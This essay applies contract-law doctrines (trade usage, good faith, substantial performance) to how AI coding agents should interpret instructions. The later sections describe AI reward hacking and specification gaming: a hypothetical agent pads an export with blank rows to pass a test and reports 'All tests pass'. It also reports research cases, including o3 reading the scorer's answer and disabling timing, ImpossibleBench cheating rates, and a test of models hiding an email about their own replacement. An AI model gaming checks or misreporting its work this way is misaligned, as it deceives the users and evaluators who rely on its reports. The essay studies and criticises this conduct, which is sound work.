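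The difference comes from how easily she can reverse the mistake, which depends on whether she notices it. The agent can change the button at any time, but a file that is missing a few orders looks like a correct file. Instead of asking, the agent could go ahead and state its assumption, for example "I counted orders by the date they were placed." Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that she reads this and catches a wrong guess for £6, and a 10 per cent chance that she misses it and loses £300. The loss from a wrong guess then averages £35.40, and the expected loss is £7.08. That is far less than £60, but asking is still cheaper. Stating the assumption would be cheaper only if she were almost certain to read it. At 99 per cent, the expected loss falls to about £1.79.

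The agent could also include every order placed or paid for in 2025, with both dates in separate columns, so that the accountant can choose. The agent then doesn't have to ask, but anyone who adds up the total column will get the wrong figure.

Now suppose she asks the agent to delete the orders for 2025 from an old database, and losing the wrong records would cost £5,000. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of error is above one in 2,500, and a short instruction usually leaves more doubt than that. The agent could first make a backup, so that a wrong guess would waste only the time needed to restore the records. The duty to warn still applies if the backup creates a risk, for example by leaving customers' addresses in a folder that strangers can open.

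The cost of a question also depends on how and when the agent asks it. If ten small points are open, each with a 10 per cent chance of a £6 mistake, ten separate questions would cost her £20 to prevent an expected loss of £6. But if the agent has to ask about the dates anyway, adding a second question to the same message might cost her only 30p and would prevent an expected loss of 60p. If she leaves the agent to work overnight and it stops at seven in the evening to ask about dates, she loses a night's work. It could instead build everything else first and leave the date rule until she is back.

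The customer must also be able to understand and answer the question. "Order date or payment date?" may mean little to someone who has never thought about the difference, but "Should an order placed in December and paid for in January count as 2025?" is easy to answer.

The rule works less well for risks to other people. If the owner wants a download link that works without signing in, her approval doesn't settle the matter as it does with the dates, because her customers would bear any loss. *Plant* suggests that the agent should explain the danger plainly and repeat the warning if she dismisses it. *Building* advises contractors that they may ultimately have to refuse to do the work.

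The calculation also assumes that the agent has noticed the ambiguity. An agent that never thought of the payment date has no p to put into the formula and will always go ahead. The law on patent ambiguity judges a bidder by what a reasonable reader would have noticed, so it treats a bidder who overlooked a glaring contradiction like one who saw it and kept quiet. By that standard, an agent would have no excuse for missing a conflict between the prompt and the repository instruction file, but it might be excused for not considering that an order could be paid for three days after it was placed.

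## What do trade custom and published standards add to an instruction?

The Defense Department's clause makes builders supply the details that contractors customarily provide, even if the drawings leave them out. Someone still has to establish what is customary. People in a trade rarely write its customs into an order because everyone they deal with already knows them, so courts let a party prove a custom and treat it as part of the deal. Trades also publish some of their expectations as standards, which can run to hundreds of pages. A customer's short order can include much of both without stating them.

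### Proving a trade usage

A trade usage is a practice so regular in a trade that people in it are entitled to expect it. Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code gives the American definition, and the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014) gives New York's version. A party who relies on a usage must prove as a fact that it exists and how far it extends, and must notify the other side early enough to prevent unfair surprise. A usage applies to people who work in the trade and to others who know of it or should know of it.

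The same section covers two narrower kinds of evidence. A course of dealing is how the same two parties behaved in earlier transactions. A course of performance is how they have behaved in the present one, if it involves repeated deliveries or payments and one side has accepted them without objecting. A court first tries to read the express terms, both kinds of evidence and trade usage as consistent. If it can't reasonably do so, the express terms prevail, followed by course of performance, course of dealing and trade usage, in that order.

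The order is easy to apply to the export button. In Germany, where people write decimals with a comma, spreadsheet programs commonly expect semicolons between the values in a CSV file. If the shop's earlier exports all use semicolons because its accountant is in Berlin, the agent should use them too, even if most programmers use commas. If the owner's message asks for commas, the agent should use commas. Her silence is weaker evidence, because under the Code, acceptance counts as a course of performance only if the person knew what she was getting and had a chance to object. If she never opened the weekly files, her silence about them doesn't show what she wants.

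English law reads a trade custom into a contract only if the custom is certain (clear enough for a court to state), notorious (well known in the trade), reasonable, and consistent with the contract. Smith, Thompson and Brown explain in *The Law Of Contracts*, an old textbook, that people in a place may follow a custom so universally that nobody could have made a contract there without assuming it. In *Wigglesworth v Dallison*, which they cite, a tenant could claim the crop still in the ground when his lease ended, because the custom of the parish gave it to him and nothing in the lease took it away. But they also quote a judge who held that if a stipulation is inconsistent with the custom, "the contract must prevail".

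### A thousand rabbits

Custom can also change what plain words mean. In *Smith v Wilson*, an English case from 1832, the parties had agreed on a price of £60 per thousand rabbits on a warren that held 19,200. By local custom a thousand rabbits meant a hundred dozen, or 1,200, so the rabbits counted as 16 thousand and the price was £960 instead of £1,152.

The Oregon Supreme Court's *Hurst v. Lake Co., Inc* (1932) cites an English case in which 1,000 rabbits meant 1,200 by local custom, along with some American examples of trade custom. A bricklayer paid "$5.25 a thousand" earned that amount by building a wall of a certain size, however many bricks it took. A lumber dealer could fill an order for 4,000 shingles by delivering eight packs that held 2,500 in total.

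The Oregon dispute began in March 1930, when Roscoe Hurst sold W. J. Lake & Co. 350 tons of horse meat scraps at $50 a ton. The contract required "minimum 50% protein" and gave the buyer a discount of $5 a ton on any scraps that tested below 50 per cent. About 140 tons tested between 49.53 and 49.96 per cent, and the buyer paid $45 a ton for them. Hurst argued that in this trade 49.5 per cent counted as 50, so the buyer owed him another $700.

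The trial judge decided for the buyer without hearing evidence, and the Supreme Court reversed. At that stage the court had to accept Hurst's account of the custom as true, and it held that custom could alter words that looked clear. People in a trade write "on top of a mass of habits", and if they want a trade term to have its ordinary meaning they should say so.

After a trial, the case returned to the Oregon Supreme Court as *Hurst v. W. J. Lake & Co* (1934). A chemist had testified that no laboratory could measure protein more closely than six-tenths of one per cent, which offered a sensible explanation for the custom. Hurst, another dealer and a man with 25 years in the by-products business at a packing company all said the trade allowed half a per cent. Three witnesses testified for the defence. The buyer's manager had conceded in a letter that scraps testing at 49.5 per cent were sold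 as 50 per cent material, but he insisted that he had written "minimum" to exclude this, because the buyer needed the discount to cover scraps that fell short. The court upheld the award to Hurst because there was some evidence to support it.

The manager had a better point than the court allowed. "Minimum" is the obvious word for someone who wants to rule out rounding. The court answered in 1932 that if this term could lose its trade meaning that way, so could every other trade term. That answer works only if the custom covered "minimum 50%" as well as "50%", which the two sides disputed. A seller can apparently prove such a custom with little more than his own memory and the support of a few colleagues.

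### The price of asphalt

The Ninth Circuit's *Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company, Inc* (1981) went further, because the custom there altered an express price. Nanakuli, a paving contractor in Hawaii, bought all its asphalt from Shell. Their 1969 contract set the price as "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery". In January 1974 Shell raised the price from $44 to $76 a ton. Nanakuli had already bid for work assuming a price of $44, and it demanded that price for the 7,200 tons the work required.

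It relied on a local practice called price protection. Government agencies awarded the largest paving contracts on Oahu and refused to let contractors raise their prices if materials became more expensive. Suppliers therefore gave notice of an increase and charged the old price for work the paver had already priced. They did so on trust; one supplier of crushed rock accepted a paver's own list of its bids without asking for documents.

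A jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800. The trial judge set the verdict aside, and the appeals court restored it. Shell argued that the relevant trade was the sale of asphalt, so the habits of companies that sold crushed rock were irrelevant. But the appeals court defined the trade as asphalt paving in Hawaii, because the island was a small market with only two asphalt suppliers and Shell's local representative knew the paving business well. Shell had also given price protection after both earlier price increases under the contract, in 1970 and 1971. Shell described both instances as acts of grace, but the court held that a jury could see them as a course of performance.

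Shell's best argument was that the contract set a price and that express terms prevail. The court replied that a usage may qualify an express term "as long as it does not totally negate it". Price protection applied only when prices rose, and only to work already committed, so it was an exception to the posted price and did not negate it.

It is hard to say whether the custom made an exception to the written price term or contradicted it. A clause that sets the price at the time of delivery matters most to the seller when the price has gone up, and that is when the custom overrode it. An English court might well have found a contradiction and left Nanakuli to pay $76. But the posted price still governed all the work Nanakuli had not yet bid for, and Shell had acted as if the exception existed both times the question came up. Shell's conduct makes the result easier to defend than the custom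 alone would. The court called the circumstances unusual, "not to say unique".

### Is there as much custom as courts suppose?

Lisa Bernstein, an American legal scholar, thinks judges should mostly stop looking for trade custom and read contracts more literally, at least when both parties are businesses. Lawyers usually defend the Code's approach by arguing that it saves parties the trouble of writing everything down and doesn't lead courts to make many more mistakes. *Custom in the Courts* (Bernstein, 2015) tested this defence against the trade usage cases that American courts decided under the Code between 1970 and 2007, and found its factual assumptions highly questionable. Bernstein thinks the approach probably increases both the work of drafting and the number of mistakes.

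Custom might cost companies more than it saves them. A company that fears a jury will find a custom the company has never heard of must draft clauses to exclude it. The problem is worst for large firms, which Bernstein singles out, because hundreds of their employees deal with the same supplier and may each do so slightly differently.

Her *The Myth Of Trade Usages* (2018) also questions whether many usages are known throughout a trade. She notes that one of the two main kinds of evidence for them is ad hoc examples. The rabbits and the shingles are examples of this kind, and colourful examples get repeated. Many practices are also local. Price protection was universal among pavers on Oahu, but that shows little about pavers in Ohio.

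Some of her earlier research concerned trades that run their own arbitration, such as the grain trade. The arbitrators are industry experts and should be the most comfortable with its customs, yet they were reluctant to decide cases on them and preferred the written rules. Critics of her work on cotton replied that she had not measured how often ordinary courts rely on custom, so nobody could tell how different the two systems were. The 2015 study partly answers this criticism by examining the courts. However, court cases overrepresent doubtful customs, because a custom that everyone accepts seldom leads to a lawsuit.

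Her proposal would also work badly for the shop owner. Two large companies can hire lawyers to write down what they want, and they benefit from a literal reading when they do. The owner wrote only eleven words, and if the agent could ignore every practice she didn't mention, she would get a file with broken addresses. The sensible lesson from Bernstein for an agent is to be careful about inventing customs. A habit the agent has seen in some projects isn't a trade usage, and it should give way to what this shop does.

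### Tugs without radios

Even a real custom can be a bad one. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, each towed three barges of coal up the American coast from Norfolk towards New York. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale followed, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey.

A weather station at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day. Four other tows had put in at the breakwater, and the masters who testified had received the morning forecast or its equivalent. The evening forecast predicted worse weather. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* had their own radio receivers, "partly a toy", but these didn't work. Only one towing line equipped its tugs with receivers, so the tugs' owner could say it had done what nearly everyone else did.

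In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable for not carrying working radio receivers. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment, so courts must ultimately decide what care requires. The receivers were cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges had no other way to learn of approaching bad weather. The masters' evidence also established causation. The master of the *Montrose* said he would certainly have taken shelter if he had received a report of the coming storm.

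Hand's famous sentence went a little further than the case needed, because he also found that there was no real custom either way, since some tugs had receivers and some did not. American courts have nonetheless treated the broader principle as law. English courts, following *Bolam*, give professional opinion more weight.

The principle matters for coding agents because language models learn from existing code and tend to repeat its most common patterns. If many small shops protect their download links badly, a model may well produce a badly protected link. Common practice would not excuse the agent, just as it did not excuse the tugs' owner. The precaution is also easy, since checking that the person requesting the file is signed in takes a few lines of code.

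### When a published standard binds

The simplest way to make a published standard binding is to name it in the contract, since publication alone binds nobody. E.ON did this with J101 at Robin Rigg, and the contractor had to follow the standard even though one of its values was badly wrong. A user does the same by writing "follow RFC 4180" in a prompt or a repository instruction file. The standard then has the force of an express term and takes priority over any custom.

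The law can also require a standard, whatever the parties agree. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the main international standard for making websites usable by disabled people. For instance, they require every function to work from a keyboard and every button to be identifiable by screen-reading software. In 2024 the US Department of Justice required state and local government websites to meet the middle of the three levels in version 2.1 of the guidelines. An agent working on a US city's website therefore has to meet that level, even if the official instructing it has never heard of the guidelines.

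The shop is a private business, so that rule doesn't apply to it. The guidelines can still count as evidence of what a competent web developer does, which is the most common way for a standard to matter when neither the contract nor the law mentions it. When a standard is only evidence, an agent may depart from it for a good reason. The agent has no such reason here, because an ordinary web button labelled "Export" meets both requirements without extra work. An arrow icon that only a mouse could click would be worse and take no less work.

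RFC 4180, a 2005 memo on the CSV format, shows how a document can become a trade usage without being a formal standard. It was published for information and describes what most programs already did. For example, a value that contains a comma goes inside double quotation marks, so that "12 High Street, Leeds" stays in one column. Spreadsheet programs rely on this rule, and any programmer who writes an export is expected to know it. An agent that misaligns the columns by breaking the rule can't excuse the error by saying that the instruction didn't mention the memo.

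But the memo's description of a CSV file as passive text that should pose no risk is out of date. Spreadsheet programs may treat a value that begins with an equals sign as a formula. A malicious customer could type a formula into the name field of an order, and when the accountant opened the export, it might send other customers' details to a website. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that works on software security, calls this CSV injection. A file can follow RFC 4180 exactly and still contain such a formula. Following the written standard is therefore not enough, just as following common practice was not enough for the tugs, and a careful programmer neutralises such values before exporting them.

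OWASP also publishes the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a long catalogue of security requirements sorted into three levels. As a whole, it would probably fail the English test for a custom. Many competent programmers have never read it, and those who have may disagree about which level an online shop needs, so it is neither notorious nor certain. But some individual requirements pass easily. Every web programmer would accept that a server should check whether someone is allowed to see customers' addresses before sending them. An agent that adds the export button should therefore make that check without being asked, but the owner can't complain that it didn't do a full ASVS review unless she or the project asked for one.

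### Whose trade is it?

The shop owner isn't a programmer, and a custom works against someone only if they know of it or should. In the 1934 Oregon decision, the court presumed that the buyer knew the custom about protein because the buyer dealt in meat scraps. A note in Smith, Thompson and Brown's textbook cites a New Hampshire case for the rule that a party relying on a trade usage must show that the other side had notice of it.

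So the owner can hold the agent to programmers' customs, because a company that sells an agent for programming invites its users to expect a programmer's habits, but the agent can't use those customs to give her less than her words suggest. For example, programmers generally store times in Coordinated Universal Time, which in summer is an hour behind British clocks. Suppose the shop's financial year ends on 31 March, when British clocks have already gone forward. An order placed at half past midnight on 1 April will have a stored time of 11.30 pm on 31 March, and an agent that exports the stored times will put it in the wrong financial year. Any programmer would understand why, but the owner asked for her orders with their dates, and to her the date is 1 April.

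The agent may also have to know the customs of the owner's trade. Large American retailers often use a calendar that divides each quarter into months of four, five and four weeks. In such a company, "March sales" can mean sales over 35 days, much as "a thousand rabbits" meant 1,200, and an agent that queries the calendar month gets the wrong total. Shell had to respect a practice that it said belonged to another trade, largely because its representative visited Nanakuli's offices at least weekly and followed the paving trade. An agent that has read the company's code, where the calendar almost certainly appears, is in a similar position. In a small candle shop, "March sales" would mean sales in the calendar month.

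The one-sidedness also affects who should have to name a standard. A bank's security team can write "ASVS level 2" into a repository instruction file and will know whether the agent has complied. The shop owner can do neither, because she doesn't know the standard exists. A rule that held agents only to the standards users name would therefore be a penalty default against the wrong party.

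## Is it a breach to exploit a gap in the wording?

The duties of quality and care, and the customs of a trade, fill gaps that neither side was thinking about. Sometimes one side notices a gap and takes advantage of it. Suppose the shop has 4,000 orders, and the project has a test that checks the new export by counting its rows. The agent's code fails on 60 old orders whose customers have closed their accounts. The agent leaves those orders out instead of fixing the fault, and adds 60 blank rows at the end of the file so that the test passes. Nothing in the owner's message or the project's files prohibits blank rows, but she would call this cheating. Contract lawyers discuss such conduct as a matter of good faith, the duty not to use the wording of a deal to defeat what the other side reasonably expected from it.

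### Good faith in American law

Section 205 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law, imposes on every party "a duty of good faith and fair dealing" when it performs or enforces a contract. Section 1-304 of the Uniform Commercial Code imposes a similar duty, and the Code defines good faith as being honest and dealing as fairly as reasonable commercial practice demands. The duty is therefore both subjective and objective. *Foundational Principles of Contract Law* (Eisenberg, 2018) explains that a party must believe its conduct is proper, the belief must be rational, and the conduct should meet commercial standards. Newman (1997) cites a comment on section 205 under which a party can act in bad faith "even though the actor believes his conduct to be justified". Its examples of bad faith include evading the spirit of the bargain.

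The American judge Richard Posner considered how far a party may take advantage of the other side's oversight. In 1968 the retailer J.C. Penney sold some properties to General Electric's pension trust and leased them back for 25 years. Paragraph 34 of the lease let the tenant ask the trust to finance improvements costing at least $250,000. If negotiations over the financing failed, the tenant could buy the property for roughly its 1968 price plus 6 per cent a year, which would be a bargain if its value had risen faster.

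By 1988 the partnership Market Street Associates had taken over the lease of a Milwaukee shopping centre and wanted to build a drugstore there. Other lenders required a mortgage, which only the trust, as owner, could give. The trust was willing to sell the centre for $3 million, but the partnership thought this far too much. Its general partner, Orenstein, then asked the trust to lend $2 million for improvements. One of his two letters mentioned the lease, but neither mentioned paragraph 34. The trust refused because it didn't make loans of less than $7 million. Some weeks later Orenstein announced that the partnership was buying the property under paragraph 34, apparently for about $1 million. He later testified that he had thought it possible, though unlikely, that the trust's manager didn't know about the paragraph.

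In *Market Street Associates Limited Partnership v. Frey*, Posner (1991) wrote that both sides lower their guard after signing a contract, and that good faith forbids the "sharp dealing" of deliberately exploiting the other party's oversight about its rights under it. He compared this to theft, which produces nothing and makes everyone else spend money on locks. He thought the parties would have prohibited it themselves if they had foreseen it, which makes good faith look much like a term implied in fact. But good faith "is not a duty of candor". A buyer may profit from knowing the market better than the seller, since otherwise few people would spend money on finding things out, and neither party has to rescue the other from a bad deal.

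Even so, the court did not find a breach. If Orenstein believed the trust knew about paragraph 34 or would surely look it up, his silence wasn't dishonest. The trial judge had decided for the trust without hearing witnesses, so Posner sent the case back for a trial on what Orenstein believed. According to Lexplug's *Market Street Associates Limited Partnership v. Dale Frey Case Brief*, the trust won that trial and the appeal that followed.

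The shop owner is also less watchful, because she has handed over the job and the passing test gives her a reason not to scroll through 4,000 rows.

### Taking back what was given up

In a 1980 article in the Harvard Law Review, the American scholar Steven Burton tried to define bad faith more precisely. He argued that people give up some of their other opportunities when they make a contract, and that a party acts in bad faith when it uses its discretion under the contract to take one of those opportunities back. Suppose a man agrees to buy a house on condition that he can get a mortgage, then finds a cheaper house and never applies for the mortgage. The condition protects him if banks refuse to lend. He is using it to regain the chance to walk away for a better deal, which he gave up when he signed.

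For the export button, the owner let the agent decide how the code should work so that it could get the orders into the file. An agent that accepts the job gives up the option of doing less, and it takes that option back if its code produces blank rows. The comparison is imperfect because the agent hasn't found a cheaper house, but it can still show where the agent's discretion ends, even without a rule against blank rows.

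Burton's account is narrower than the Restatement's, which also refers to community standards of decency, fairness and reasonableness. Feinman, in *Good Faith and Reasonable Expectations*, favours the wider approach and thinks that good faith, like the rest of contract law, protects the reasonable expectations that an agreement creates. Some courts read the duty of good faith much more narrowly than either account. Feinman criticises the decision in a case where Burger King allowed a new restaurant at an air force base near two that a franchisee already ran. The court rejected the franchisee's good-faith claim because he could not point to an express term that Burger King had broken, an approach under which good faith adds almost nothing to the written contract. Farnsworth, in *Ten Questions About Good Faith and Fair Dealing*, describes American courts that refuse to treat the duty as an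 independent ground for suing.

Even a strict court would probably find against the agent, because a blank row isn't a "customer order". Good faith matters more when the conduct does fit the wording, as it did in a dispute over British trains.

### Working to rule

In 1972 British railway unions told their members to refuse overtime and "work to rule" in order to bring the railway to a halt. The judges in *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)* had to decide whether this broke the workers' contracts, because the government's power to intervene depended on it. The workers followed some rules to unreasonable lengths, such as the one requiring them to satisfy themselves that the engine was in order. They ignored another rule requiring them to make every effort to keep the trains running and prevent avoidable delay.

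The Court of Appeal held that the work to rule was a breach. Lord Denning said that a driver could normally answer that he was only obeying the rule book, but "what makes it wrong is the object with which it is done". He also said that the drivers had misread the rules, which they should have interpreted reasonably, as a whole, and in the way the railway applied them in practice. Lord Justice Buckley relied on an implied term that a worker must not wilfully defeat the commercial purpose of the contract, even if he keeps to "the literal letter of the agreement".

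Both judges required more than obedience to the words, but not unlimited helpfulness. The workers had no duty to work on Sundays or rest days, so they could refuse even if they wanted to be obstructive. Buckley added that an employer couldn't use the implied term to demand excessive hours or unsafe work. Lord Justice Roskill observed that people can perform a contract properly without goodwill, although performance without it may easily turn into breach. Thompsons' *Burgess and others v Stevedoring Services Limited [2002] IRLR 810*, by a law firm that acts for trade unions, presents a later Privy Council decision from Bermuda as a change from Denning's emphasis on motive.

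Denning's two reasons lead to different answers for an agent. Suppose a repository's instruction file tells agents to run all the tests after every change, and the tests take two hours. An agent corrects twelve spelling mistakes in the comments, which can't affect how the program behaves, and wastes a day by running the tests after each correction. If the breach lies in the wish to disrupt, the agent probably hasn't committed one, but if it lies in reading the rule unreasonably, the agent is in the same position as the drivers.

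### England and Canada

English judges decided *ASLEF* under the implied terms of employment contracts, without relying on a general duty of good faith, which English law lacks. In 1987 Lord Justice Bingham wrote that English law had instead developed "piecemeal solutions" to problems of unfairness. Mr Justice Leggatt tried to go further in *Yam Seng v International Trade Corporation* (2013). A company had given a distributor the right to sell Manchester United toiletries in Asia and elsewhere, and misled it about shop prices in Singapore. Leggatt saw no difficulty in treating a duty of good faith, with honesty at its core, as a term implied in fact in an ordinary commercial contract. He also thought that long contracts that depend on trust and cooperation, which he called relational, might require the parties to share information. He judged conduct objectively, by whether reasonable and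 honest people would find it commercially unacceptable in its context.

Later English judges have mostly accepted the duty of good faith for relational contracts and resisted it elsewhere. In 2016 Lord Justice Moore-Bick warned that parties would invoke a general principle to undermine their agreed terms as often as to support them. But in 2019 Mr Justice Fraser implied the duty into the Post Office's contracts with the people who ran its branches.

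Canada's Supreme Court went further, but only on dishonesty. In *Bhasin v Hrynew* (2014), Harish Bhasin sold education savings plans for a company called Can-Am under a contract that renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice. Can-Am wanted to merge his business with a competitor's, misled him about its plans, and then gave notice, as the contract expressly allowed. The court held that parties must not lie to or knowingly mislead each other about matters directly linked to performing the contract, and awarded Bhasin $87,000. They have no general duty to volunteer information. The parties may relax the duty of honesty in some contexts but can't remove its core, so it is partly mandatory.

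In 2020 the same court extended this to half-truths and to silence that knowingly creates a false impression. This matters for the padded file because the agent's report "All tests pass" would be true, but the owner would conclude from it that she has a complete list of orders.

### Is the duty too vague to follow?

Critics say that nobody can plan around a duty this general. MacMahon (2015) quotes a description of good faith as "an intangible and abstract quality with no technical meaning". Robert Summers, whose work shaped section 205, conceded that the phrase had no general meaning of its own and defined it by the kinds of bad faith it excludes. Because the duty is vague, a careful company must guess what a judge will find unfair or pay for clauses that rule out such a finding.

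Feinman replies that lawyers tolerate the same vagueness elsewhere. A person can escape a contract made under duress if an "improper" threat left no "reasonable" alternative, and neither word has a precise definition. Posner replies on economic grounds that without the duty, parties would have to spend more on elaborate clauses and on investigating each other. His argument is plausible for obvious tricks but less so for borderline conduct, where uncertainty also creates costs.

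One useful question from the clear cases is whether the plan would still work if the other side knew about it. If Orenstein had told the trust what paragraph 34 meant, the trust would probably have negotiated. If the agent had told the owner about the 60 blank rows, she wouldn't have accepted the file. The question doesn't settle every case, because the railwaymen disrupted the service openly, and an agent that announces the blank rows hasn't tricked anyone but still hasn't finished the job. But an agent can usually answer this question before it acts, and it can't usually do that with "community standards of decency".

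### When agents exploit tests

AI researchers call the agent's manoeuvre specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal instruction or measure while defeating its purpose. The row count is the measured part of the job, and the multitasking model predicts that rewarding it heavily will draw effort away from the rest. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes an experiment much like the padded export. Models had to complete several written tasks and save the answers in one file, but the file describing one task was empty. The models knew that a script would check only that every task had an answer in the right basic format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and invented a summary of an article that didn't exist.

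When the researchers added a line telling models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the gaming rate fell to 7 per cent for Grok and below 3 per cent for every other model. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Gaming across their wider set of experiments was 32 to 170 per cent higher afterwards, which suggests that models learn some of this behaviour in training. The researchers acknowledge that hidden ambiguities in the set-ups may have left models unsure what was correct.

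Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) reduced that doubt in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description, for example by expecting 3 where the description required 2. They told the agents to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so an agent could pass only by disobeying. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of one set of tasks drawn from real software projects, but 2.9 per cent of a comparable set of short puzzles.

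Wording mattered a great deal for some models. On another set of puzzles, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent under looser instructions to 1 per cent under the strictest, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, still cheated 33 per cent of the time. The loosest instruction told agents both to follow the description and to pass all the tests. Because the two conflicted, this was a patent ambiguity, so the agents had some excuse for choosing the tests, though not for failing to mention the conflict. On one set of the software projects, letting agents stop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent, but it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

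The researchers who measure AI progress face a practical version of the legal question, because they have to decide whether gamed work counts as work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. Its estimate depended on how it scored the cheating:

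| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Even with cheating counted as failure, the plausible range was 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as failure is the closest of the three to the law's approach, since the refusal letter gave Orenstein no right to the property if he had obtained the letter by a trick. But it may understate what the model could have done honestly.

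### Judging an agent without knowing its motive

Posner needed to know what Orenstein believed. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an attempt to learn something similar about o3. Asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that searched the computer's memory for the answer the scorer had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the timing. A comment in the code explained the shortcut. After o3 had produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did adhere to the user's intention.

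The ten answers show that o3 could recognise, when asked, that it had departed from the user's intention. They don't show that it considered that intention while it worked, or that it wanted anything in the way Orenstein wanted a cheap shopping centre. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real consequences. A simple misunderstanding doesn't explain these results well.

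Courts infer people's purposes from their conduct because they can't look inside them either. After the trust refused the loan, Orenstein sent a letter saying that he would look for money elsewhere, which the trial judge could read as an attempt to lull the trust. Researchers can get better evidence about a model's purpose by running it again with one fact changed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had models sort a user's emails, including one that suggested replacing an AI assistant. In one version this was the email assistant, the role the model was playing, and in the other it was an assistant for a different program. A model that hides the email more often in the first version is favouring itself, whatever is going on inside it.

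Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in simple text-based worlds with a hidden safety score. In a test of whether they would let themselves be interrupted, models scored well because they had misunderstood the environment.

The objective half of good faith is enough to decide whether the work is acceptable. Leggatt's standard of reasonable and honest people and Denning's demand for a sensible reading of the rules both apply to the blank rows, whatever the agent knew or intended. Motive matters more for preventing a repeat. If the agent misunderstood the test, the owner can explain it. If it understood and went ahead anyway, an explanation may help as little as it did with o3, and she would do better to have the test compare the order numbers in the file with those in the database.

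## How far may the work depart from the letter of the instruction?

An agent that pads a file with blank rows has plainly not done the job. Departures that do no visible harm are harder to judge. A builder might fit another brand of pipe that carries water just as well, or an agent might build the export with a different library that produces the same file. For building work, English and American courts apply the doctrine of substantial performance, which lets a builder who departs from the contract only in minor ways collect the price, less a deduction. Courts give sellers of goods much less latitude.

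### The Reading pipe

The classic American case is a dispute over plumbing. The builder Jacob & Youngs put up a country house for George Kent at a cost of more than $77,000. The specification required wrought-iron pipe "of Reading manufacture". Kent moved in after work stopped in June 1914, and the following March he learned that some of the pipe had come from other factories. His architect told the company to redo the plumbing. Most of the pipe was by then inside the walls, so replacing it would have meant demolishing substantial parts of the house. The company left the pipe in place and sued for the last $3,483.46 of the price.

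In *Jacob & Youngs, Inc. v Kent*, Cardozo (1921) ruled for the company, writing for a majority of four judges to three. Only the maker's name, stamped on the pipe every six or seven feet, distinguished one brand from another, and Kent's architect had missed the difference when he inspected the pipe. A subcontractor had made the mistake through inattention. The trial judge had refused to hear the company's evidence that the other brands matched Reading pipe in quality, appearance, value and cost.

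Cardozo thought no formula could separate important departures from trivial ones. He told courts to weigh the purpose of the requirement, the desire it was meant to satisfy, the excuse for departing from it, and the cruelty of enforcing it. A substitute that is harmless in plumbing might matter in a work of art. Builders had "no general license" to install whatever they considered "just as good", and the parties could make every detail a condition of payment if they said so clearly. He also said that anyone who departed from the contract on purpose must "accept the penalty of his transgression."

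Judge McLaughlin, writing for the dissenters, gave a different account of the facts. The house needed between 2,000 and 2,500 feet of pipe. The company's superintendent had reminded the plumbing foreman of the Reading requirement, and together they checked the first delivery of about 1,000 feet. After that the foreman ordered more pipe without naming a maker, and nobody checked what arrived. When the subcontractor later uncovered about 900 feet, only 70 feet of it was Reading pipe. McLaughlin thought such gross neglect amounted to intention. He also thought Kent's reasons were irrelevant, because an owner is entitled to what he ordered even if he ordered it on "a mere whim". He quoted an older New York judgment, under which an owner who orders a plain Doric column doesn't have to accept a more expensive Corinthian one.

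McLaughlin has the better argument about carelessness, because the company knew the requirement and stopped checking. Kent was also withholding less than 5 per cent of the price, which was unlikely to ruin the builder. Cardozo is more persuasive about the remedy, since tearing open the walls would have cost a great deal and given Kent pipes that worked just like the ones he had.

### Half an inch

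A buyer of goods can be far stricter. The New York State Senate's *Buyer's Rights on Improper Delivery* gives the state's version of section 2-601 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which lets a buyer reject a whole delivery if the goods "fail in any respect to conform to the contract". This is called the perfect tender rule, and it has exceptions for deliveries in instalments and for contracts that limit the buyer's remedies. The buyer may instead keep all the goods, or keep some units and reject the rest. According to the official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes with its own version of the section, a buyer who keeps imperfect goods doesn't lose any other remedy.

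The English counterpart is the House of Lords' decision in *Arcos v Ronaasen*. Arcos sold wooden staves for making cement barrels under contracts that gave their thickness as half an inch. An umpire measured the staves after they had lain in the rain for nine months. Of the 28-inch staves, 4.3 per cent were exactly half an inch thick, 85.3 per cent were up to a sixteenth of an inch too thick, and the rest were thicker still. The umpire found that the wood was fit for barrels and had been "commercially within" the specification when shipped.

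The buyer could still reject all the staves. Lord Buckmaster (1933), in *Ronaasen & Son v. Arcos Ltd*, said that a buyer doesn't have to accept the commercial equivalent of what it bought. Lord Atkin agreed: "A ton does not mean about a ton, or a yard about a yard." A seller who wants a margin should ask for one, and these contracts did allow a range for the staves' breadth. Atkin would ignore only microscopic deviations. He accepted, however, that trade usage can change what a figure means, as it did for the protein in Hurst's meat scraps.

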